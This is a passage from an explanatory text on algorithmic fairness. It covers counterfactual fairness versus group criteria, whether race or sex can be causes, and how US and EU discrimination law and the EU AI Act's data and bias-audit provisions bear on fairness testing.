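If $X$ follows a normal distribution in each group, this satisfies demographic parity. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on the correlation between a person's value of $X$ as a woman and the value the same person would have had as a man. If the correlation is 1, the prediction never changes. If it is 0.5, a woman one standard deviation above the women's average would be expected, as a man, to be only half a standard deviation above the men's average, give or take 0.87 standard deviations. No experiment can measure this correlation. Similarly, the predictor in the two-coin example satisfies demographic parity under both models but is counterfactually fair under only one.

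Rosenblatt and Witter disagree with Silva about whether the analyst may choose the causal model. They start with only a predictor and, in their words, "can build a causal model of our choice". They acknowledge that the equivalence can fail if someone has already specified the model. Silva treats the model as a claim about how the data came about, so it can be wrong. His view fits the purpose of counterfactual fairness better, because a woman who asks what would have happened if she had been a man is not asking about a model invented to suit the lender's predictor. But Rosenblatt and Witter's proof is a useful warning to anyone reading an audit that a developer who is free to choose the causal model can certify any predictor that satisfies demographic parity.

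They also compared the methods on the law-school survey. Their simple alternative takes a student's ordinary predicted grade, finds its rank within the student's own group, and assigns the grade at the same rank among all students. Its typical error was 0.921, compared with 0.936 for the method based on estimated knowledge. The method based on unexplained differences had a lower error, 0.908, but did not achieve demographic parity. The simple method also preserves the order of students within each group, whereas the causal methods reordered a sample of 40 Black men. Rosenblatt and Witter consider a stable order more trustworthy. Silva replies that instability is expected in this dataset, because race, sex and test results predict grades so weakly that even ordinary predictions rank students very differently from their actual grades.

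### When a group test can stand in for a causal one

Counterfactual fairness can coincide with demographic parity or with other group criteria. Anthis and Veitch (2023) show in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* that the matching criterion depends on how the bias entered the data.

| Source of bias | Example | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|
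| Errors in the label | Race affects whether the police record a crime, but not whether a person commits one | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the label | The data cover only patients who had laboratory tests, and both disease and social class affect who has them | Equalised odds |
| Selection on the inputs | The data cover only a bank's customers, and both financial records and the protected attribute affect who becomes one | Calibration |

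In the first case, a counterfactually fair predictor uses only information that race does not affect. That information is unrelated to race, so the predictions are too. In the second, selection links class to disease within the dataset. But the information that class does not affect remains unrelated to class among people with the disease and among people without it, so the error rates are equal across classes. In the third, people with the same prediction have the same chance of repaying, whatever their group. For yes-or-no decisions, Anthis and Veitch define calibration as groups having equal repayment rates among people approved and equal repayment rates among people refused.

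These results would let an auditor test for counterfactual fairness without calculating counterfactuals, but they require three assumptions. The first is that nothing in the model causes the protected attribute or shares a hidden cause with it. The second is that the link between the protected attribute and the label is "purely spurious", meaning that once the analyst knows a person's group, all the information their record holds about the label is in the part that group membership does not affect. This excludes cases where prejudiced employers turn women away and some of those women default on loans because they have no wage.

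The third assumption is faithfulness, which means that the predictor must not satisfy the group criterion merely because effects cancel out. This is hard to believe if a developer has trained the predictor to satisfy demographic parity, since the training may have made the effects cancel, as they do in Silva's standardised score. Silva names Anthis and Veitch's paper among those that readers should check for missing causal assumptions.

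Anthis and Veitch also identify cases in which counterfactual fairness does not reduce accuracy. A fair predictor usually looks less accurate on biased data, but the developer may want it to work in a population without the bias. They prove that the best counterfactually fair predictor is also the most accurate predictor in that population if the bias came from selection on the inputs. This also holds for selection on the label if the label is equally common in both populations. The guarantee does not cover errors in the label, because the training data doesn't include the true labels.

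To test this, they gave the people in the Adult dataset an invented protected attribute, made it affect the recorded race, and introduced each bias in turn. The table shows accuracy on the unbiased data.

| Source of bias | Ordinary predictor | Without the protected attribute | Counterfactually fair | Trained on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the label | 80.3% | 81.1% | 82.0% | 86.7% |
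| Selection on the label | 85.7% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Selection on the inputs | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 86.8% |

With errors in the label, the fair predictor scored almost 6 points below the ordinary one on the biased data and nearly 2 points above it on the unbiased data, though still well below a predictor trained on correct labels. In each case, the fair predictor came within half a percentage point of satisfying the matching group criterion. The experiment confirms the mathematics, but the researchers built the data to fit their assumptions, so the results are not evidence that real datasets fit them.

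### The Pareto objection

Anthis and Veitch assume that the protected attribute has no effect on the true outcome. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider a college where race affects students' opportunities and preparation, and therefore whether they graduate. They argue that in such cases causal rules can harm the people they are supposed to protect.

The college has places for only some of its applicants. A stakeholder values each admitted applicant at their chance of graduating, plus a bonus $\lambda$ if they belong to an underrepresented group. An administrator who cares only about graduation has a $\lambda$ of 0, and one who cares more about diversity has a higher $\lambda$. An admissions policy is strongly Pareto dominated if some other policy fills no more than the available places and every stakeholder prefers it.

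The theorem says that policies satisfying counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness or two related causal rules are almost always strongly Pareto dominated. It rests on these premises:

- The rule applies to the final decisions, and the number of places is limited.
- A policy's value to a stakeholder is the sum of the values of the people it admits.
- Stakeholders agree on whether each applicant is worth admitting at all and on the order of applicants within each group. They may differ over how much weight to give diversity.
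- Applicants' values vary continuously, without large numbers of people tied at the same value.

"Almost always" has a technical meaning here. Exceptions exist, but they require a coincidence in the distribution of applicants, like drawing exactly 0.5 when picking a random number between 0 and 1.

The reasoning is easiest to follow for one of the related rules, a causal version of equalised odds. It requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and among those who would not. A policy that isn't dominated must admit everyone above some cut-off for their group, since otherwise the college could replace a weaker applicant with a stronger one from the same group, which everyone would prefer. Choosing one group's cut-off determines the other's, because the rates among future graduates must be equal, and the number of places then fixes both. The rates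 among applicants who would not graduate will therefore be equal only by coincidence.

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants and computed the best policy under each causal rule, with a diversity bonus worth a quarter of a graduate. For every rule, another policy would have produced both more graduates and a more diverse class.

Counterfactual fairness and a path-specific rule against the effect of race through coaching did worst, and both forced the college to hold a lottery. In a simple example, the college knows only each applicant's race and whether their test score was high or low, and some people with each score would have had the other score if their race had been different.

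1. Find the kind of applicant with the best chance of admission, for example high scorers in the first group, and call their chance $p$.
2. If they had belonged to the second group, some would have scored high and some low. The rule requires their average chance in that case to be $p$ as well.
3. Nobody's chance is above $p$, so high and low scorers in the second group must both have a chance of exactly $p$.
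4. Low scorers in the first group would also have been among those people if their race had been different, so their chance must be $p$ too.

If the college has places for a quarter of the applicants, everyone has a 25% chance of admission, however well prepared they are. If the college also knows applicants' ages, and race does not affect age, it may admit people by age but still not by test score.

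The college avoids a lottery if race changes everyone's score by the same amount. In the linear example, coaching adds exactly 5 points to the score of each member of the advantaged group, so a cut-off 5 points higher for that group satisfies the path-specific rule. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect uniform effects to be rare, which seems right for race and test scores. The lottery therefore results from both the fairness rule and uncertainty about individuals' counterfactuals.

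### Replies to the objection

Silva does not discuss this theorem, but he rejects the general complaint that counterfactual fairness fails to produce Pareto-optimal decisions. In his view, the definition only limits what information a prediction may use. A college can predict grades fairly and then also consider other goals when deciding whom to admit, such as a minimum number of students from poor families. He admits that the abstract of the original paper used "decision" and "prediction" interchangeably. His argument works when a counterfactually fair score is one input to a decision, but not when the final decision must itself be counterfactually fair, because adding a preference for one group will usually break the rule.

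A second reply concerns what stakeholders count as a good result. Nilforoshan and colleagues count graduates under present conditions, in which prejudice may be one reason some students fail to graduate. Silva considers a business owner whose neighbours' prejudice makes the business more likely to fail. A bank that relies on the most accurate prediction refuses the loan and leaves the prejudice in place. Silva suggests that governments or charities could share the cost of failure, so that the bank can lend and the owner does not bear the whole risk. He concedes that without such help a fair prediction may not be good for the owner, since the risk of default is real.

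The theorem also leaves out anyone who values the rule for its own sake, because "every stakeholder" means everyone who judges a policy only by who gets in. Someone who believes that a college must never let race affect admission along a certain path may prefer a fair policy even if it produces fewer graduates and less diversity. The theorem doesn't quantify the loss from a causal rule, which could be as severe as replacing selection with a lottery or too small to matter.

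Switching to a group criterion would not necessarily avoid the problem. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalised odds, which uses no counterfactuals.

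## Can race or sex be a cause?

Counterfactual fairness and path-specific rules both rely on arrows from race or sex to other variables, such as income or choice of department. Some statisticians think such arrows are meaningless because nobody can change a person's race or sex. Some legal scholars and philosophers reject them because they think many of the supposed effects of race and sex are part of what race and sex are.

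### The manipulation argument

In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) limits causes to things that could "in principle" be treatments in an experiment. He considers three explanations of why a student did well in an exam: her teacher coached her, she studied, or she is a woman. Coaching can be a cause because the same student could have gone without it. Studying is a doubtful case because it was her own choice. Being a woman is an attribute, so for Holland the third explanation means only that women did better than men in the exam.

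In Holland's framework, the effect of a treatment $t$ on a person $u$, compared with a control condition $c$, is $Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$. Both terms have to be about the same person, but Holland argues that if an attribute changed, the person would no longer be the same.

Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, rejects this argument but sets it out clearly:

1. A person's race is a necessary property, one they could not have lacked.
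2. Someone of one race therefore could not have been of another.
3. So no claim about what would have happened to them as a member of another race can be true, except in the empty sense in which anything follows from an impossibility.
4. The difference $Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$ is therefore undefined for race.
5. For every cause, that difference is defined.

If all this is right, race is not a cause. Holland takes the same view of sex.

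Marcellesi denies the fifth premise using one of Holland's examples. Holland doubts that achievement in primary school can cause a pupil's choice of secondary school, because it is hard to imagine achievement as a treatment. But achievement can determine which schools admit a pupil, so Marcellesi concludes that some real causes do not fit Holland's framework.

Marcellesi also denies the first premise, arguing that a person might have been of another race even if no experiment could have brought this about. He nevertheless describes an experiment in which researchers alter embryos' genes at random thirty days after conception and swap the embryos between mothers. This randomises both the biological and the social factors that determine race. The experiment would be immoral and is beyond present technology, but Holland allows for such obstacles. Marcellesi admits that it fails if race depends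 on who someone's biological parents are. This is a serious exception, since ancestry is central to many people's idea of race.

The argument is weaker for sex. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* points out that being born with one X and one Y chromosome is a clear alternative to being born with two X chromosomes. It also lists causes nobody can control, such as the movement of tectonic plates, which causes earthquakes. This example is a good reply to anyone who limits causes to feasible interventions, but Holland required only that an experiment be possible in principle.

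It is also hard to say when the "treatment" happens. If it happens at conception or birth, almost everything in a person's file comes later and may be one of its effects. Moving it to the day of a loan application does not help, because a woman who had always been a man would have had a different life before that day. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, compares this to asking how Hillary Clinton's inauguration in January 2017 would have affected the number of people using Washington's Metro. Clinton could not have been inaugurated unless many earlier events had also been different.

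### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, answer both objections by studying perceptions of race or sex instead of the traits themselves. The treatment then applies to the decision-maker, such as an employer, at the moment they first perceive the applicant's race. An experimenter can change that perception by changing the name on a résumé, as in a paired test. The applicant's education and work history came earlier, so an analyst can hold them fixed.

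The choice of moment can affect the outcome of a lawsuit. Kohler-Hausmann describes the United States Department of Justice's case against the sheriff of Alamance County, North Carolina. An expert analysed 20,059 traffic-stop forms to see whether deputies treated Latino drivers differently after stopping them. The judge found the analysis inadequate, partly because it did not adjust for factors such as drivers' behaviour towards the deputies. But a deputy who has already noticed a driver's ethnicity may provoke that behaviour or describe it unfairly. On Greiner and Rubin's approach, adjusting for the behaviour could hide the discrimination the expert was looking for.

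Their approach leaves out discrimination that happened before the decision-maker perceived anything. Greiner, in *Timing Is Everything*, says it works well only if we are willing to "exonerate the decision maker" for earlier events. The law often does this for employers, who can usually judge applicants on the education they have. But suppose a university spends less on women's sports because its female students are less interested in sport. Earlier stereotypes probably shaped their interests, so we might not want the university to use that lack of interest as an excuse.

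The approach also needs a particular decision-maker. Greiner (2006), in *Causation and Manipulation, V*, says it suits studies of decisions by a jury or a single firm, but not studies of the effect of gender on salaries nationwide or of a candidate's race on elections.

These limits matter a lot for predictors. If the lender's model never receives an applicant's name or sex, there is no perception of race or sex to change. This approach therefore misses a penalty for employment gaps, just as a paired test does.

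Suppose an employer identifies race only by skin colour and pays darker-skinned workers less. If skin colour and race do not match perfectly, the employer will underpay some people outside the targeted racial group, but not everyone in it. Marcellesi thinks this is discrimination by colour, not race. That is a fair point about definitions, but a test of the employer's behaviour is still just as useful.

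### The constitutive argument

Kohler-Hausmann thinks the debate about manipulation misses the real problem, which is whether changing the signs of race isolates the effect of "race alone". She doubts that it does. The signs themselves can clearly be changed. In a 1984 television sketch, for example, the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and gets a $50,000 loan from a bank without collateral or identification.

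Kohler-Hausmann takes the constructivist view that slavery, segregation, immigration law and other social practices created today's racial categories. On this view, race is a system of social meanings, and skin colour is only a sign of it. An applicant's race affects what their qualifications mean to employers, so employers do not see the two separately. She compares searching for the effect of race alone to asking how being Germany instead of Uruguay affects a country after setting aside history, language and institutions, even though nothing would be left to have an effect.

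Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply this argument to causal graphs. They distinguish causing something from constituting it, or being part of what it is. A thrown rock causes a window to break, but August doesn't cause summer in the northern hemisphere, because it is part of summer by definition. Similarly, Sunday Mass and belief in the resurrection seem to be part of Catholicism rather than effects of it. One Catholic can stop going to Mass and still be a Catholic, but if all Catholics went to a Jewish service on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean what it does now.

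Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the same is true of sex as a social category. Part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society is that people regard mathematics as a subject for men. The Berkeley graph, however, treats choice of department as a separate effect of sex. Its equations are

$$D = f(S), \qquad A = g(S, D),$$

where $S$ is sex, $D$ is department and $A$ is admission. Causal models assume modularity, which means that an analyst can replace one equation and leave the others as they were. Here, the analyst could change how sex affects the choice of department, $f$, without changing how departments treat each sex, $g$.

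A small invented university shows what could go wrong. It has 100 applicants of each sex.

| Department | Women who apply | Men who apply | Women admitted | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 20 | 80 | 40% | 50% |
| History | 80 | 20 | 20% | 20% |

The university admits 24 women and 44 men. If women chose departments as men do and $g$ stayed the same, it would admit 36 women. But the mathematicians may admit fewer women because they think of mathematics as male. If 80 women applied every year, that idea might disappear and the department might admit half of them. The university would then admit 44 women, and the gap would close.

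A defender of causal graphs could reply that this graph merely lacks a variable. An analyst could add the mathematicians' attitudes, with an arrow from the previous years' applications, and predict the 44 correctly. This seems a good answer to the numerical problem.

It does not answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's point about meaning. They imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. Her decisions are irrational and may be wrong, but they are not like sex discrimination, because earlobes have no social significance. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would be a different kind of wrong. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann therefore argue that the direct arrow from sex to admission is objectionable because of the social pattern that the graph shows as a separate effect. They doubt that we can learn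 whether today's admissions are discriminatory by asking about a world without that pattern.

The argument is weaker against claims about one person. If a single woman applies to mathematics instead of history, the meaning of being a woman does not change, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that such individual changes are easy to imagine. They object to using these changes to separate sex from its social meaning. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), they extend the objection to perceived race, arguing that people's perceptions of race and of other features partly constitute each other.

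### Which alternative world?

Even someone who accepts counterfactuals about race has to say which alternative world those counterfactuals describe. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) imagine a woman named Nora who is refused a loan, and consider the claim that she would have got it if she had not been Latina. On one influential philosophical account, we judge this claim by looking at possible worlds similar to ours in which Nora is not Latina. But "similar" is vague, and different ways of ranking worlds by similarity can give contradictory answers.

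Suppose a lender's score is an applicant's income in thousands of dollars, plus 15 points if past borrowers in her neighbourhood usually repaid. The lender approves scores of 50 or more. Nora earns $40,000 and gets no points for her neighbourhood. All the numbers, including those in the table, are invented.

| What changes along with Nora's race | What stays the same | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
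| Name and appearance | Neighbourhood, upbringing and ancestry | 40 | Refused |
| Name, appearance and neighbourhood | Upbringing and ancestry | 55 | Approved |
| All of these and her upbringing, which raises her income to $46,000 | Ancestry | 61 | Approved |
| All of these and her ancestry | Unclear | Unknown | Unknown |

The first row is a paired test. The last row is the hardest to interpret because Nora would have had different parents, and their child probably would not have been Nora. But if her ancestry stays the same, people who define race by ancestry will say that her race has not changed. Sex is less of a problem here, since the same parents can have a son or a daughter, but the analyst still has to decide whether upbringing changes.

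Kusner and colleagues' definition changes a person's race and holds only their background factors fixed. Kasirzadeh and Smart inaccurately describe it as holding everything else about the person fixed. A related difficulty remains, though, because somebody has to decide whether Nora's neighbourhood is an effect of her race or a background factor, and the decision changes the verdict. Kasirzadeh and Smart ask analysts to make such choices and value judgements explicit.

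### Defences of race and sex as causes

Kusner and colleagues treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many more specific interventions. The rows of Nora's table are examples. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, similarly describe race as made up of many elements, and researchers can vary some of them, such as names, dialect or neighbourhood.

Kohler-Hausmann objects that changing one element may alter the effects of the others. Researchers can partly check this by varying two elements in the same experiment, for example by sending out résumés with every combination of two names and two addresses. The results will show whether a Black-sounding name matters more with one address than the other. Such an experiment could not show what the name would mean in a society with a different racial history.

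Other defenders say that race and sex are causes without any need for shorthand. Glymour and Glymour argued this in their 2014 commentary *Race and Sex Are Causes*. Kohler-Hausmann cites it for the conditions under which race and sex can count as causes even if the word "cause" is reserved for interventions or events. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, complains in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* that "no causation without manipulation" has become a dogma in some fields.

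Marcellesi argues that we can't explain racial discrimination unless race can be a cause. He imagines a society with one employer, who pays members of group A 30% less than equally qualified members of group B because he thinks work done by As is worth less. The natural explanation is that an A worker earns less because she is an A, and would have earned more as a B. Kohler-Hausmann could agree that race explains the gap, but she would say the explanation depends on what the racial category consists of, not on the effect of an isolated trait.

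*The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* calls the dispute "something of a storm in a teacup" for that field. It accepts that race and sex can be causes in a general sense, but says more care is needed with specific claims, such as that a group of white people would have had a 20% lower risk of a disease if they had been Afro-Caribbean. The distinction is also useful in audits, because "race affects who gets loans" is much easier to defend than a precise switch rate.

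Researchers can also replace the disputed question with a clearer one. VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *On the Causal Interpretations of Race in Regressions Adjusting for Confounding and Mediating Variables*, ask how much of a racial inequality would remain if people of different races had the same distribution of wealth and status early in life. The intervention is on childhood circumstances, not on race. Kohler-Hausmann replies that in a society changed so radically, race might no longer be related to health in the same way. Her objection is stronger for a change to the whole society than for a programme that helps a few thousand children.

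Later philosophical work has looked for a middle position. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* argues that researchers can treat race as a cause in some cases, and that well-designed experiments can still detect some kinds of discrimination. *Causal Agnosticism about Race* argues that race often fails the conditions for a good causal variable, and recommends suspending judgement about whether it is a cause.

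### What an analyst can still ask

The table applies these positions to the woman who complained to the lender.

| Position | Questions that survive | Questions that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Holland | Do approval rates differ between men and women? How would a different lending rule change them? | Did her sex cause the refusal? |
| Greiner and Rubin | Would a loan officer have approved the same file with a man's name on it? | How did her sex affect her life before she applied? |
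| Hu and Kohler-Hausmann | How does the lender treat women, and is that wrong given what being a woman involves in this society? | How much of the gap is due to sex alone? |
| Kasirzadeh and Smart | Would she have got the loan if certain stated facts had been different and others the same? | Would she have got it as a man, with nothing more specified? |
| Kusner and colleagues | Would she have got it as a man, under a stated causal model? | None of the above, if the model's assumptions hold |

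An analyst can avoid much of the dispute by changing the lender's model instead of the woman's sex. Suppose the model lowered her score because of a two-year employment gap. The analyst can retrain it without that variable and score her file again. This is a possible treatment in Holland's sense, and it doesn't require imagining her as a man. If the new model approves her, the analyst knows that using employment gaps made the difference. To find out whether the gap had anything to do with her sex, the analyst would still have to ask why she was out of work.

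## What the law requires of audits and tests

For decades, courts have had to ask how an employer would have treated someone of another race or sex. American and European law both recognise two kinds of discrimination, one based on how a decision-maker treated a person and the other on how a rule affects a group.

### Disparate treatment and the "but for" question

In American law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids it in employment, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids it in lending.

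The Supreme Court applied Title VII's test in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020). Gerald Bostock, a county employee in Georgia, lost his job after he joined a gay softball league. Title VII lists sex but not sexual orientation, so the Court had to decide whether an employer who fires a man for being gay fires him because of his sex. Justice Gorsuch's method was to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Suppose an employer has two equally good employees, a man and a woman, who are both attracted to men, and fires only the man. If the man had been a woman, he would have kept his job, so his sex was a "but for" cause of the dismissal.

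Justice Alito objected that this comparison changes sexual orientation as well as sex, because a man attracted to men is gay and a woman attracted to men is not. In his view, an employer that would also fire a woman attracted to women treats both sexes alike. The two justices disagreed about what to hold fixed, much as analysts can disagree about whether Nora's neighbourhood should change along with her race.

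A paired test comes closest to the "but for" question, since both change the attribute at the moment of decision and leave the rest of the file unchanged. Counterfactual fairness is broader because it also considers how the attribute affected the rest of the file. If a lender refuses anyone with a long employment gap, a woman with such a gap has no claim of disparate treatment, even if she would have had no gap as a man. She would have a claim if the lender had adopted the rule to keep women out.

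Equal results for groups do not excuse discrimination against individuals. In *Bostock*, the Court gave the example of an employer who fires Hannah for being insufficiently feminine and Bob for being insufficiently masculine. He treats men and women about equally as groups but has discriminated twice. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the employer took larger pension contributions from women because women live longer on average. The Court accepted that the statistic was accurate but still ruled against the employer. An employer can therefore break the law by using a model that takes sex into account, even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

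The law and the paired test differ in two ways. Under Title VII, an applicant can win by showing that sex was a "motivating factor", even if the employer would have made the same decision without it, although she then can't get damages. A switch rate would miss her case because it counts only decisions that change. Disparate treatment also requires intent. A paired test can show that a language model gives lower scores to applicants with Black-sounding names, but it cannot show that the employer who bought the model knew about this or wanted it.

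### Disparate impact

A disparate impact claim does not require proof of intent to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required a high-school diploma for its better jobs. In North Carolina, where it operated, 34% of White men had one, compared with 12% of Black men, and employees without diplomas were doing the same jobs well. The Supreme Court held that the requirement was illegal even if the company had not intended to discriminate.

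Congress wrote the rule into Title VII in 1991. A case goes through up to three steps.

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice selects fewer people from a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that a less harmful practice would serve the same purpose and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

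The impact ratio and the z-test are relevant only to the first step. An employer may be able to justify a practice with a ratio of 0.7, so that ratio does not prove a violation. Courts also consider statistical significance, so they may find a violation even when the ratio is 0.85.

An employer can't justify a test that disadvantages one group by pointing to fair overall results. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written test to decide who could be considered for promotion. About 54% of Black candidates and 80% of White candidates passed, a ratio of 0.68. The agency then promoted a larger share of Black candidates than White candidates, 23% against 13.5%, and argued that the overall result was fair. The Supreme Court disagreed because the candidates who failed the test had lost their chance at promotion. The same reasoning counts against averaging a hiring vendor's results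 over hundreds of jobs, as in the pymetrics case.

American law also forbids some statistical remedies. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex, so an employer can't equalise error rates by setting a separate cut-off for each group. The ban is also an obstacle to a counterfactually fair predictor that subtracts the effect of race from each applicant's score.

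### Direct and indirect discrimination

Under the European Union's equality directives, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation". The words "would be" allow a comparison with an imaginary person, so a paired test is relevant evidence. Because a claimant does not have to prove intent, the test is more useful there than in the United States.

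Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The directives set no equivalent of the four-fifths ratio.

| Legal rule | Closest test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment (US) | Paired test | Whether the employer intended it |
| Disparate impact (US) | Impact ratio and z-test for each practice | Whether the practice is necessary, and whether a less harmful one exists |
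| Direct discrimination (EU) | Paired test | Whose situation is comparable |
| Indirect discrimination (EU) | Comparison of rates between groups | Whether the rule is justified |

Facebook's job advertisements show why the last column matters. In France, the platform showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and advertisements for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that Dutch and French equality bodies both found discrimination in 2025. Facebook's owner, Meta, based its defence on how its algorithms work rather than on the numbers. It argued that they simply look for the people most interested in an advertisement, as a sports brand does when it advertises in a sports magazine. In causal terms, Meta accepts the path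 from sex through interests to advertisements, which the equality bodies reject.

### What Article 10 of the AI Act requires

Discrimination law mostly works through complaints after the event. The EU's AI Act adds a duty to look for bias beforehand in "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in employment, credit, education and welfare. Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that develops such a system and puts it on the market, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses it.

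The European Commission's *Article 10* sets out the current text, which covers training, validation and test data. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Its statistical properties must suit the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and it must reflect the place and setting of that use. This supplies a reference population, which many dataset makers don't specify. For example, the data for a lender's model for hauliers would have to represent hauliers, not the general public. But the Article sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently" and doesn't specify whether to use proportional shares, equal shares or a minimum count. A provider can also meet the requirements by combining several datasets, so one skewed dataset is not necessarily a breach.

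Providers must examine the data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination or harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and take appropriate measures against those biases. They must pay particular attention to systems whose outputs affect their future inputs, such as a system that directs police patrols using arrest records from earlier patrols. They must also identify gaps in the data and ways to fill them.

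Article 10 requires providers to formulate their assumptions about what the data, including labels, "are supposed to measure and represent". A company that used the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need, as the American health-care algorithm did, would have to state that assumption. Article 10 does not forbid bad assumptions as such, and it does not require any of the five group criteria.

### Sensitive data for detecting bias

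An auditor can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them, but European data-protection law normally forbids using "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so a lender can usually record them under the ordinary rules.

The AI Act originally had an exception for providers of high-risk systems, in Article 10(5). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted that paragraph and put a wider exception in a new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. Providers of high-risk systems may use special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, on these conditions:

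- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits re-use of the data and protects it with up-to-date security measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
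- The provider's records explain why the data was strictly necessary.

Article 4a extends the exception to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, if the bias could cause the kinds of harm listed in Article 10. An employer can now check a system it bought from someone else, though the extension doesn't require it to. The change kept the "strictly necessary" test. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data-protection authorities had asked legislators to keep both the test and clear limits on the scope.

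Two of the conditions may hinder good audits. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would stop a provider from giving an outside auditor the column that records ethnicity. The deletion rule would stop anyone from rechecking an old result against the original data.

### Dates and self-assessment

Providers may use Article 4a now, but most do not yet have to comply with Article 10. The Digital Omnibus moved the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The official reason for the delay is that standards and national authorities were not ready.

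A hiring model that a provider puts on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers further copies of the same model sold after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but a private employer could use an unchanged model indefinitely without its provider having to meet Article 10.

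Most providers will also assess their own compliance, including providers of hiring and credit models. Of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, can currently require assessment by an outside body.

### The draft standards

Technical standards will determine much of what "sufficiently representative" and "appropriate measures" mean in practice. If a provider follows a standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the provider complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

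By December 2026, only one standard written for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, had reached that stage. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and the Commission cited the standard on 14 October. The standards on bias (prEN 18283) and dataset quality (prEN 18284) are still drafts. The dataset standard will define ways to measure representativeness, completeness and correctness, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*.

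The bias draft opened for public comment in October 2026. As Napolitano describes it, a provider must identify the groups at risk, choose and justify a fairness metric for each risk, and fix the acceptable margin of error before testing. According to the draft, no system can optimise all the metrics at once. The provider has the burden of proving, through its tests, that the system is acceptable. Tests of the data and the system's output are compulsory, while tests of its real-world effects are only recommended. The results go into a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation.

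Fixing the margin beforehand is a safeguard, because a provider that sees its results first can choose whichever metric it passes. But the provider still chooses the metric. *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the project by the German standards institute DIN, says the draft covers bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their own specification of the system. A company that specified a model to predict spending might not count the resulting bias as unwanted.

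Critics may have little chance to change this. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft with enough support in the comment round can skip the final vote, and the comments are then addressed only in the next version. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for more openness in how these standards are written (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

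### Summaries of training data

Providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, have a separate duty to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's template for the summary covers the main public datasets, the types of licensed and user data, and the most heavily scraped web domains.

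These summaries give outsiders some information about closed datasets, but they are not demographic audits. A list of domains does not show how often women appear beside the word "sailor" or how much African American English a filter removed. Researchers can best use the list to choose public data from similar sources to audit instead.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes the law as one of the first in the world to require independent bias audits of algorithms. An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor and must not have helped build or use the tool.

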